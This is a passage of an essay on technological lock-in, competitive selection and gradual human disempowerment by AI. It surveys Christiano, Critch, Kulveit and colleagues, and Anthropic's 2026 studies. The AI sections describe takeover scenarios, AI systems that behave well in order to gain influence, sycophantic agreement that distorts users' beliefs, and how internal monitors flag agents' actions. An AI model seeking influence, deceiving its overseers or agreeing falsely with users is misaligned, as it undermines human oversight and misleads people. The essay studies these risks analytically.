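The standard objection, which Puffert attributes to the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, is that people can foresee some of this. If a company owned B, it could sell B below cost at first and raise the price later. With the payoffs in the table, it would have to compensate the first 20 buyers, at a cost of about 63 units, and later buyers would then choose B without compensation. If the company waited until 50 people had adopted A, it would have to compensate 37 buyers, at a cost of about 207 units. An owner with foresight can therefore prevent a bad result,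 but the cost rises quickly with delay. If the owner succeeds, the technology also has a controller, because one company planned the outcome and profits from it. Arthur's model therefore describes loss of control only for technologies that nobody owns, or whose owners cannot predict how they will develop.

Arthur's model fits part of Winner's snowmobile case, since many later buyers switched because their neighbours already had. But Arthur assumed that new adoptions do not affect people who have already chosen, whereas the herders who kept their skis and sleds became worse off each time a neighbour switched. The model explains how a community can become committed to a machine, but not how this affects people who cannot afford it.

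### The dispute over the QWERTY keyboard

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, who developed it for a typewriter whose typebars jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. Remington began making the machine in 1873, but at the start of the 1880s there were probably no more than about 5,000 in the United States. Other firms sold typewriters that had no typebars and did not need the layout. Some used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row had ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words.

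In David's view, the spread of touch typing from the late 1880s decided the contest, because teachers first taught it on the Remington keyboard. Offices bought QWERTY machines because they could find typists trained on them, and typists learned QWERTY because offices had the machines. Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, but typists could not easily change their habits, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY too. David described the system of machines, typists and schools as "nobody's design".

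David also thought the industry had chosen the wrong keyboard. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists retrained on August Dvorak's patented layout gained enough speed to repay the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that there was "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak's layout. They distrusted the Navy figures, partly because Dvorak himself had reportedly run the tests. They preferred a 1956 government study in which typists who had switched to Dvorak's keyboard made less progress than those who got extra practice on QWERTY. They also cited ergonomic studies that found an advantage of only about 2 to 6% for Dvorak's layout.

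Even an advantage of that size could matter to some people. According to *The Dvorak Keyboard*, typists in the Navy's 1944 study needed an average of 52 hours of training to regain their old speed. If Dvorak's layout is 5% faster, they would recover those hours after roughly 1,000 hours of typing. That might take a full-time typist less than a year, and someone who types for an hour each working day about four years. But David observed that employers had little reason to pay for training that a typist could take to another firm. Typists had little reason to pay for it themselves if few offices had Dvorak keyboards. A worthwhile improvement could therefore have gone unused, unless the 1956 study was right and there was no improvement.

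In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay defends the original design. He calculates that typing Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities* on an 1896 Remington would have moved neighbouring typebars in succession about once in 860 words with QWERTY, compared with once in 27 with Dvorak's layout and once in 14 with an alphabetical one. Kay concludes that QWERTY owed its success to good design, not luck. His argument is convincing for machines with typebars, but it doesn't explain why firms whose machines could not jam also adopted the layout.

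Kay accepts that lock-in occurred and provides some of the best evidence for it. In 1897 the Underwood company introduced a typewriter that let typists see what they were typing. Its typebars were arranged differently, so QWERTY no longer did much to prevent jams. Underwood used QWERTY anyway because it had already become the standard, and jamming remained a problem for decades.

Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's argument about typing lessons. They suggested that manufacturers could have trained typists on other keyboards, but gave no evidence that any did so in the early years. They mainly argued that switching now would cost more than it saved, and Puffert thinks this claim stands. David's main claim was that the keyboard's history explains why people use it, which can be true even if nobody should replace it.

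Lock-in to a worse product may still be rare. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) cites the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who looked for it in laboratory markets and found no examples. This is some evidence that people are better at coordinating than Arthur assumed. But changing one's mind in a laboratory game is far easier than retraining every typist in an office.

### A costlier case

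Britain's coal wagons are a stronger example of loss of control than QWERTY, on which little depends. British railways used very small wagons until the mid-twentieth century, long after other countries had changed to larger ones. Puffert reports an estimate by the historian Peter Scott that modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But collieries and other firms owned many of the old wagons, and the law required the railways either to carry them or to pay their owners high compensation. The railways would also have saved little until most of the small wagons were gone.

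Each owner therefore had a reason to keep a system that was bad for the industry as a whole. After the Second World War the government nationalised the railways and the mines, and the wagons were soon replaced. The change became possible once a single owner could make the decision, which suggests that the wagons themselves were not the main obstacle. Van Vleck estimated much smaller savings, but mostly because she assumed that ownership and the law would stay as they were.

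Companies can coordinate a change by agreement, without being nationalised. In 1886 the railways of the American South agreed to bring their tracks close to the northern standard, and their workers moved the rails on more than 11,000 miles of line in about two days. If the people involved could easily have agreed to change a bad arrangement, lock-in is therefore a poor explanation for its survival.

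### When competition does the choosing

Arthur's model explains why a society may get stuck with one technology, but not why different societies so often end up with the same ones. If small accidents decided everything, different countries should end up with different technologies. Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale University, suggested an answer in a 2015 article on technological determinism.

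Dafoe complained that people mostly used "technological determinism" as a label for dismissing other people's claims. He sorted the claims given that label by how autonomous their proponents considered technical change and how strongly they thought technology shapes society. A writer can emphasise one without the other. Ellul's idea of self-augmentation, for example, is about how technique grows, while Winner's technological imperative is about what a machine requires from the people around it. Bimber had reserved "determinism" for outcomes that could not have been different, but Dafoe allowed for degrees.

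He also argued that constructivists and determinists can both be right within certain limits, which he called scope conditions. The most important is the scale of analysis. A historian who studies one factory or the first twenty years of the bicycle will find people arguing over designs that could have turned out differently, while one who compares continents over several centuries will see that firearms and railways spread to societies with very different beliefs. Hughes's three cities show both patterns. They organised their electricity supply differently around 1900, but all later became part of large regional networks.

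Dafoe proposed a mechanism he called military–economic adaptationism to explain the similarity at large scales. People can invent and organise in many ways, but societies that choose weaker methods tend to lose wars or markets to those that choose stronger ones, though they may copy their rivals to avoid this. Either way, the weaker methods become rarer, even if most people would have preferred to keep them. Dafoe treated this as a special case of a wider theory of selection, in which the preferences of social groups can also determine which technologies survive.

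An invented example shows how quickly such selection could work. Suppose one group of societies adopts a method that lets its economy grow by 5% a year, while the rest of the world refuses it and grows by 2%. If the faster group starts with 1% of the total, its output is 1/99 of the others' output. That ratio rises by a factor of 1.05/1.02 each year, so the groups are equal when

(1.05/1.02)^*t* = 99

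This gives *t* = ln 99 / ln(1.05/1.02), or about 159 years. If the faster group grows by 20% a year instead, it takes about 28 years. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of any real economy.

The difference matters for control because people have much longer to notice and respond in 159 years than in 28. The slower group does not become poorer in either case. After 159 years of 2% growth, its economy is about 23 times as large as at the start, and only its share has fallen. Unequal growth alone does not force anyone to adopt the faster method. A smaller share becomes a loss of control if the faster group uses its wealth to conquer the slower one, outbid it for resources or shut it out of trade.

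Competition should remove methods that put a society at a serious disadvantage, but inefficiencies too small to lose a war, such as a poor keyboard layout, can survive. Accidents and local politics can still decide many of these smaller matters. This makes Dafoe's account compatible with Arthur's, but also harder to test, because a defender can say that any inefficient method survived because its disadvantage was too small to matter.

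Dafoe's mechanism gives Ellul's argument a firmer basis. Ellul had said that anyone who keeps an older method will lose to competitors, but he wrote as if this applied nearly everywhere. If competition is the cause, people should be able to keep older methods where their rivals are weak or far away, but only until strong rivals arrive.

### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Japan's restriction of firearms, which Hanks and Hanks cited, seems to be a good test of this. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, when regional warlords were fighting one another. Japanese smiths soon learned to make them, and within a few decades large armies were using them in battle. Tokugawa Ieyasu defeated his main rivals in 1600, and his family ruled Japan until the 1860s. Noel Perrin, an American writer who taught English literature, argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that the Japanese then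 largely abandoned firearms and went back to the sword. In his account, the government took control of gunsmiths and reduced its orders, and the samurai disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a trained swordsman. Perrin saw this as evidence that a society can turn back from a dangerous technology.

Historians of Japan have questioned much of this account. The regional lords kept guns and trained gunners, and gunnery schools continued to teach. David Howell showed in 2009 that villagers commonly kept guns to protect their crops, and that officials treated these guns as farm tools. Japan regulated firearms, and for a long time its gunsmiths made few improvements to them, but it did not give them up.

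Even this more modest restraint fits Dafoe's account. Guns spread quickly while the warlords were competing. After the Tokugawa government suppressed a rebellion in 1637–38, Japan had no major war for more than two centuries and faced little pressure to develop better weapons. Foreign powers then increased that pressure. News of Britain's victory over China in the Opium War of 1839–42 alarmed Japanese officials, and American warships arrived in 1853. By 1868 both sides in a Japanese civil war were using imported rifles.

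Japan responded more slowly than a simple theory of competition would predict. Russian raiders attacked Japanese outposts in the north in 1806 and 1807, and a British warship entered Nagasaki harbour in 1808, but for decades the government did fairly little to modernise its weapons. Officials could treat a few ships as a local nuisance, but they found China's defeat much harder to dismiss, which suggests that a rival has to seem dangerous before competition has much effect.

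The absence of serious rivals therefore probably explains much of why the restraint lasted. It is hard to be more certain, because without rivals there was also no war, and people who are not fighting have little use for better guns. To separate deliberate restraint from lack of interest, a historian would need cases in which lords or gunsmiths wanted to develop new weapons and the government stopped them. The peace also depended on a controller inside Japan, not only on distance. The Tokugawa rulers had defeated the other lords, limited their castles and made them spend much of their time in the capital, where the government could watch them.

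Explanations based on competitive selection leave out the possibility that rivals will agree to limit competition. In 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington that restricted their battleships, and they scrapped ships they had already built or started. Battleships are hard to hide, so each government could be fairly confident that the others were complying. The limits lasted until the end of 1936, two years after Japan announced it would withdraw.

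## Gradual disempowerment by AI, 2019–2026

In Dafoe's account of competition, the winning societies still need people to work, pay taxes and fight. Several AI researchers argue that if these societies no longer needed them, the result would be gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. Two blog posts anticipated much of the argument before six researchers set it out at length in 2025.

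### Goals that are easy to measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, then a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, wrote that he thought an AI catastrophe could happen more slowly than in the usual picture, which he doubted, of a malicious system suddenly overpowering everyone. For example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice in an election can try many messages and keep whichever work best. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. Machine learning, which improves a program by trial and error against a score, therefore does more for persuasion than for good advice.

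Christiano expected this to distort institutions. Suppose a police force uses AI to bring down reported crime. Some of the AI's methods will prevent crimes, but others will discourage victims from reporting them. Officials can correct the measure when they notice, but as the methods get more complicated, they will need AI to help with the corrections, and that AI will also need a measurable target. Meanwhile, people may be getting richer, so they may never agree that something has gone wrong.

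This is close to Winner's account of the school test, in which teachers came to care about whatever the test recorded. But Christiano's scenario can happen without any change in what people want, because citizens may go on wanting less crime but lose the ability to tell whether they have it.

The second half of the post does involve a controller. Christiano feared that training might produce AI systems that seek influence, since such systems would behave well for as long as good behaviour earned them more influence. In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that readers would miss the story's ending, in which AI systems command military force. Christiano agreed that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps within about a year of things going wrong, though his median expectation was that people would avoid the catastrophe altogether. Shulman also doubted that the slow stage could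 last. He thought people who still had fairly reliable AI would use it to repair the damage, and people who had lost the power to do so would soon lose nearly everything. If he is right, a loss of control without a controller would be a brief stage before AI systems took control themselves.

### Processes that continue whoever takes part

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described disasters that no single person or machine causes. He compared them to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and he catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front. Critch called any process that tends to continue in this way, whoever carries out the steps, a "robust agent-agnostic process".

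Critch's main example is a story that he tells in several versions. In one, companies buy software that does the work of managers, and later software that does the work of engineers. In another, software takes over the engineers' work first. In a third, banks automate themselves to keep up with their customers. Each time, companies that automate less fall behind, and the most automated ones trade mainly with each other. Eventually they use up land, water and air that people need to live. He attributes the shared ending to competition, since any company that doesn't pursue faster production loses business. He concludes that fixing or shutting down one company's AI would not be enough, and that people would also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

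Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the concept, added under the username tkgilbert that the structure of a market, such as whether it has monopolies, regulators or unions, explains more than what particular firms do. Critch also declined to treat these processes as agents, so he avoids the charge of reification that Leo Marx brought against writers on technology.

Critch defines this kind of process as one that would not change if other people held office, so any such process meets one of the tests for loss of control by definition. His stories illustrate the idea but are not evidence that such processes exist, because he wrote every version himself and gave them all the same ending. Better evidence would come from industries that automated in different orders, under different managers, and still had much the same outcome.

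### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin *Gradual Disempowerment* by observing that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. They think this is partly because people act deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and partly because institutions need people. They believe the second reason matters more but is easy to overlook, because nobody has ever seen a society whose institutions didn't need people. For example, a government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep them alive, reasonably healthy and reasonably willing to cooperate.

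If AI does this work instead, both reasons weaken. A strike has no force when the employer can do without the strikers. AI may also be better than people at supplying harmful things that institutions already reward, such as addictive entertainment. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the damage would spread from one institution to the next until people could no longer command resources or influence events, and perhaps could not feed themselves.

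The Gdańsk shipyard strike of August 1980 shows how being needed can give people political leverage. Polish workers had no free elections, but the communist government could not run the shipyards without them, and within three weeks it agreed to allow independent trade unions. The government imposed martial law the following year, so the workers' leverage was limited.

### The economy

Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and that wages and other payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of it for over a century. People therefore provide most of the demand and much of the supply. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others. If AI can do nearly every kind of mental work, workers may have no other tasks to move to.

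Firms have several reasons to replace workers with AI. An AI system can work all night, and its owner can copy it for the price of more computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must pay social security contributions and a minimum wage for people but not for software. Expectations can also speed up the shift to AI. A student who thinks AI will soon do translation may not train as a translator, and the resulting shortage gives firms another reason to use AI.

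In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues use as an illustration, wages rise while some tasks still need people, then collapse before automation is complete. Cheap machine work at first makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but eventually too many people compete for too few of them. Someone who looked only at wages could easily see no cause for concern until quite late in the process.

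Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer but lose their share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The first can lead to the second. Suppose households receive all of a country's income, 100 units a year. Some decades later the economy produces 1,000 units, and households receive 300 of them through investments and state benefits. Their income has tripled, but their share has fallen to 30%. If automated firms bid up the price of land and energy fivefold, households can afford only 60% as much of either as before.

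The automated firms would presumably have owners, and if those owners directed the other 700 units, a small group of people would be in control. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this could happen, but think owners may also hand over so many decisions that ownership gives them little control. Christiano had imagined AI advisers persuading investors that they were having an effect. Kulveit and colleagues also cite a comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its wealth. This shows that property doesn't guarantee power, but it is weaker evidence that everyone could lose power at once, because the aristocrats lost theirs to other people.

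### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues make an evolutionary argument about culture. They think ideas, customs and stories have been limited in how harmful they can be because they spread from person to person, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and read most of what circulates, an idea could spread without benefiting people. People were slow to learn to recognise spam, and AI could test new messages far faster than people learn to resist them.

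The milder outcome has been compared to the situation of the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, although their cultures have little influence within modern states. Human culture might similarly flourish at the edge of a culture produced mostly by AI.

This is the least convincing of the three cases. The old limit on harmful customs was very loose, since Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for many centuries. The main example of a cultural pattern that spreads through machines is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations online, the posts became training data, and other companies' models could then imitate the character with little prompting. But Kulveit and colleagues admit that it did little harm, and they report that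 developers noticed the problem and now usually adjust their models to prevent it.

### The state

Governments have depended on citizens for taxes, soldiers and administrators. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence helped bring about public education and wider political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey him. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government, and the security forces gathered to stop them held back. A government with automated surveillance and weapons would not have to worry about soldiers or police refusing orders.

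The law could also become harder to use. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who still vote on legislation but ask AI systems what to pass, how to word it and what the existing law says. Citizens might keep all their formal rights but need an AI system to find out what they are.

The best existing evidence for the gradual disempowerment argument comes from rentier states, whose governments live on oil or similar revenue instead of taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Norway is an exception. It has earned a great deal from oil since the 1970s but has remained democratic, probably because its democracy was already well established. This suggests that good institutions can survive the loss of at least part of the need that helped create them. But Norway still depends on its citizens as workers, officials and conscripts, so its example isn't evidence of what would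 happen if a government didn't need its citizens at all.

### Why people might not stop it

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can work in either direction, so one institution may not correct another, even if voters want the government to regulate AI companies. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to sway politicians and public opinion, and AI companies already have an interest in resisting some regulation.

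"Gradual Disempowerment" also argues that a remedy in one part of society can create a weakness in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, nobody goes hungry, but citizens depend on the government for their living while the government no longer depends on their taxes. Similarly, a government that protects people from manipulation by AI has to decide what they may see, which gives it more power over their opinions.

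Pensioners are a reason to doubt part of this argument. Many live mainly on state payments, yet politicians in most democracies take great care not to annoy them, because they vote in large numbers. A vote can evidently still give a person influence after they stop working. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that younger people expect to become pensioners, and that human officials still count the votes and enforce the result.

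Competition also makes it hard to refuse AI. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision will be slower than its rivals, and a country that limits AI may fall behind economically and militarily. The greater these disadvantages, the more people gain by getting around limits on AI, so Kulveit and colleagues regard them as temporary measures at best. They recommend measuring the problem, improving democratic procedures and perhaps developing AI delegates to represent people's interests, but they say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan. They also quote Critch's 2024 estimate, a personal judgement not derived from a model, of about a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to extinction.

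In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI companies, supported slowing AI development, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. President Trump and other technology executives opposed the idea. If the companies' leaders want to slow down and still cannot, that will be much stronger evidence for the claim about competition than a hypothetical story is. If they do slow down, the claim will look too pessimistic.

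### Parallels with Ellul and Winner

The January 2025 version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, cites neither Ellul nor Winner, and Critch's post names neither of them. The paper does cite Christiano's post and Dafoe's 2015 article on technological determinism. Dafoe's influence is therefore documented, while the similarities to Ellul and Winner are parallels without a documented link.

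The closest similarity is to Ellul's automatism. Kulveit and colleagues describe managers and officials who resist replacing people with AI much as Ellul described anyone who keeps a less efficient method. Since the pressure comes from competition, as in Dafoe's account, a firm without serious rivals should be able to keep its staff as long as it likes.

In both drift and gradual disempowerment, many people make sensible decisions that add up to something nobody chose. Winner's drift has no single direction, but Kulveit and colleagues predict a decline in human influence. Their claim is stronger than his and easier to disprove. If AI strengthened people's influence in some institutions and weakened it in others, that would fit Winner's account but count against theirs.

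Winner's five patterns of reverse adaptation also have rough equivalents:

| Winner's pattern | Nearest equivalent in Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Organisations control their markets | Automated firms serve other AI systems, so household spending matters less |
| They control their regulators | AI companies resist rules that would reduce their profits |
| They look for a new mission | States pursue their own survival instead of their citizens' interests |
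| They create the needs they serve | AI companions and entertainment exploit people's weaknesses |
| They announce a crisis | Governments adopt AI for fear of falling behind their rivals |

The last of these is a poor match because Winner was describing officials who choose which threats to report, while the rivalry between states may be real.

In gradual disempowerment, unlike in earlier accounts of autonomous technology, the system stops needing the people inside it. Winner's power company advertises appliances because it has to sell its electricity to someone. His senator votes for the bomber because workers in his state want the jobs. Even Ellul, who compared the worker to a slug in a slot machine, thought the machine needed the slug. All these people can withhold something the system needs, even if they seldom do, but people in the later stages that Kulveit and colleagues describe no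 longer can.

Reverse adaptation should then fade, because changing people's wishes is pointless once their money and votes no longer matter. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts both that AI systems will manipulate people intensively and that people will become irrelevant. These predictions are consistent only if they describe different periods, because manipulating people is worthwhile mainly while they still control something.

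### Has it already happened?

Some of Ellul's readers think all these warnings come too late. The English writer Paul Kingsnorth, who draws on Ellul in *Against the Machine* (2025), treats AI as the latest product of a "Machine" that has been reshaping modern life for centuries. L. M. Sacasas, who wrote the blog The Frailest Thing, argued in 2023 that AI was more revealing the end of a world than causing it. Ellul himself had reached much the same conclusion by 1988.

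On this view, there is little human control left for AI to take away. Whether that is right depends on whether being needed ever gave people any control. Events in Gdańsk and Leipzig suggest that it did, since in both places a government had to give way to people it could not do without. A follower of Ellul could answer that the Polish strikers changed their terms of work but still worked in a large industrial plant with production targets. That is true, and it shows that the two sides mean different things by control. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with whether people can still influence the institutions they live under, while Ellul asked whether anyone could turn a whole civilisation away from the pursuit of efficiency. A society could have lost control in Ellul's sense long ago and still have a great deal to lose in the sense Kulveit and colleagues use.

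The claim that control has already been lost is also very hard to test, because its defenders can treat any reform as superficial. The claim might discourage people from protecting the influence they have, although Kingsnorth urges his readers to set limits on the technology they use.

### Measuring what happens in conversations

Until recently there was hardly any large-scale evidence on how AI affects human influence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*, so all four had a stake in the findings.

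Researchers examined conversations with Claude for what they call situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered in this sense to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so someone who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars is no less empowered. Because a transcript seldom reveals what a person values, the researchers mainly looked for the potential for disempowerment. In one group of conversations, for example, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner. Claude supplied complete messages, with emojis and instructions on when to send them, and the users appeared to copy them almost word for word.

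One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each kind of disempowerment. The most common severe problem was distortion of reality, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. Typically, Claude had agreed too readily with something the user already believed, such as a story of persecution, rather than inventing a falsehood. Severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had followed, and found that users had acted on distorted beliefs in about 0.048% of conversations and had taken actions they seemed to regret in about 0.018%.

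About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorting reality. Actual harm is probably more common than they could detect, since a user who regrets taking Claude's advice may never come back to say so. The ratings are also somewhat uncertain. When the researchers checked them against human judgements, more than 95% were within one level, but that is a generous standard on a four-level scale because it counts a rating of "severe" as agreeing with a person's "moderate".

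Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not say why, and the kind of people who give feedback may have changed. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This is Christiano's worry on a small scale, because a company that trains its assistant to earn approval may reward the answers that leave people worse off. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some people may simply like to hand over their decisions.

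### Measuring AI's share of the work

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude carries out. It uses a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI works without any human. At level 4 Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, where AI does at least large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at level 5.

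The main reason for caution about the 26% figure is the method behind it. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff and AI had done each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Anthropic was therefore reporting on itself, using its own product as the judge. If the model tends to overrate Claude's contribution, the 26% is too high, although a constant bias would not by itself explain such a steep rise since February.

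METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had already criticised Anthropic's earlier survey about the use of its models. Its review of the company's February 2026 risk report found that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed (METR, 2026). Work records are probably better evidence than a survey, but outsiders would need to rate a sample of the same tasks before anyone could rely on the exact figure.

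Kulveit and colleagues predicted that people would come to rely on AI to check AI, and at Anthropic they already do. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time. An automatic monitor checked every action beforehand and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of the most serious to people. Staff also supervise the agents in their daily work, so people read more than those 50 transcripts.

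Other company data suggest that people have handed over doing the work more readily than deciding what work to do. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that 77% of business uses of its programming interface were automated, compared with about half of uses of the Claude website. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool. In a typical session, people made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. If that division holds, a high score on the index is compatible with firm human control. But Winner thought that choices about means could gradually change the ends, so he would have been less reassured.

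Neither the study of conversations nor the index measures control over a whole society. Sharma and colleagues deliberately left that out of their definition, so their study counts people as empowered if they fully understand their situation and act on their own values, even if they have no influence over their employer or government. The index covers one company and measures who does the work, not who could stop it. Automation alone doesn't determine whether people can stop the work. A board of directors might be able to halt a fully automated laboratory quickly, while a ministry staffed entirely by people might be unable to cancel a project that everyone had come to depend on.

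Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures that would come closer, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the amount of money it spends without supervision, and how much elections still change what governments do. Another measure could draw on Winner's idea of temporarily giving up a technology. A company could take back some work from AI for a month and record whether staff could still do it, what it cost, and whether competitors pulled ahead.

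## Whether the older objections apply to gradual disempowerment

Critics of Ellul and Winner complained that both underrated the people who choose, resist and redirect machines. Jedlička (2026) makes much the same complaint about gradual disempowerment in *Why do we need social singularity?*, a preprint released in August. He concentrates on the account by Kulveit and colleagues and an earlier one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh.

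### Harms that accumulate

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) compares two ways AI could cause human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. In the decisive version, a single superintelligent system causes the catastrophe abruptly. In the accumulative version, many smaller disruptions weaken society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived.

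Her example is an imagined 2040 in which nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs have gone and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made people distrust what they see, governments watch their citizens closely, and criminals can break into household devices. Attackers then use AI to shut down power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash, people riot, and regional conflicts grow into wars while governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate.

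Most importantly, each disruption in this story makes the next one harder to repair. Suppose a region has eight power failures a month and its engineers can fix ten. If an attack on the telephone network slows them to six repairs a month, the backlog grows by two every month, even though failures are no more common. Kasirzadeh thinks the modern world is more exposed to this than earlier civilisations were, because its parts depend on one another far more closely.

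Her scenario ends differently from gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues describe institutions that may keep working very efficiently without serving people, whereas the institutions in her scenario break down. Her scenario also includes people who intend serious harm, such as the attackers, though none of them planned the whole collapse. That makes it closer to Winner's drift than to Ellul's automatism.

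### Is it determinism?

Jedlička calls both accounts technologically deterministic, referring mainly to their method. In his view, they extend technical and economic trends into the future and treat society as something those trends act on. This criticism can apply even to accounts that aren't deterministic in Bimber's strict sense, on which nothing else could have happened, because a writer can believe that the future is open and still describe only one version of it. Jedlička grants that a focus on technology can be useful because it draws attention to limits that will apply whatever people want, such as the supply of energy.

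He cites Winner's 1977 book when describing the view that technology develops more or less autonomously and overpowers society. Winner is an odd example of that view, because the drift Winner describes consists entirely of things people decide to do.

Jedlička's more precise objection is that feedback in both accounts is "exclusively" positive, so society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". Positive feedback strengthens a change already under way, while negative feedback works against it, as a thermostat does.

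Jedlička's objection is overstated. Kasirzadeh draws the path of rising risk as a zigzag to allow for local recoveries. In her scenario, citizens resist surveillance, but governments respond by watching them more closely, and the riots after the blackouts make matters worse. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts, regulation and taxes on AI revenue, and say that people can still intervene. Both accounts therefore include opposition, but neither works out the conditions under which it might win, and Jedlička is right on that narrower point.

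### What could change the path

Jedlička proposes to fill the gap with social mechanisms, his term for recurring processes through which people and institutions affect how a technology spreads. One is interpretation. If enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail and withdraw their money, it will fail. He expects reactions to AI to depend on beliefs in a similar way. When a company dismisses workers because its managers made bad decisions, the public may blame AI and protest about AI instead.

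People who share an interpretation may then organise. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on the industry, opposed by people who have lost work or independence because of it. His historical examples are the Luddites and the Swing Riots, in which English farm labourers broke threshing machines in the early 1830s. He admits that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. Britain's government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and in 1812 made machine-breaking punishable by death.

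The 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which he also mentions, is a better example for him. The writers stayed out for 148 days and won a settlement that barred studios from requiring them to use AI. But studios had no other way to get usable scripts at the time, so the case also fits the view that people have influence for as long as somebody needs their work.

Path dependence can also send AI in different directions, because early decisions limit later ones. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, for example, settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks. A comparable decision today is whether a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Once other people have copied the weights, the company can't take them back. But path dependence can also entrench disempowerment, since firms and ministries that come to rely on AI will find it harder to go back.

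Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global. He expects the European Union, with its stronger protections for workers, to absorb job losses better than the United States, and the Chinese government to keep a tighter hold on how firms use AI. There are already some signs that countries are diverging. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) mentions a recent Chinese court ruling that restricts firms from laying off workers because AI can replace them. A ruling like this protects people who already have jobs, but an employer can still leave a post empty when someone retires.

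Kulveit and colleagues had considered divergence too. They warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may be in the countries where people have the least influence. Divergence therefore helps only if the cautious countries can withstand the economic loss, so the argument again depends on competition.

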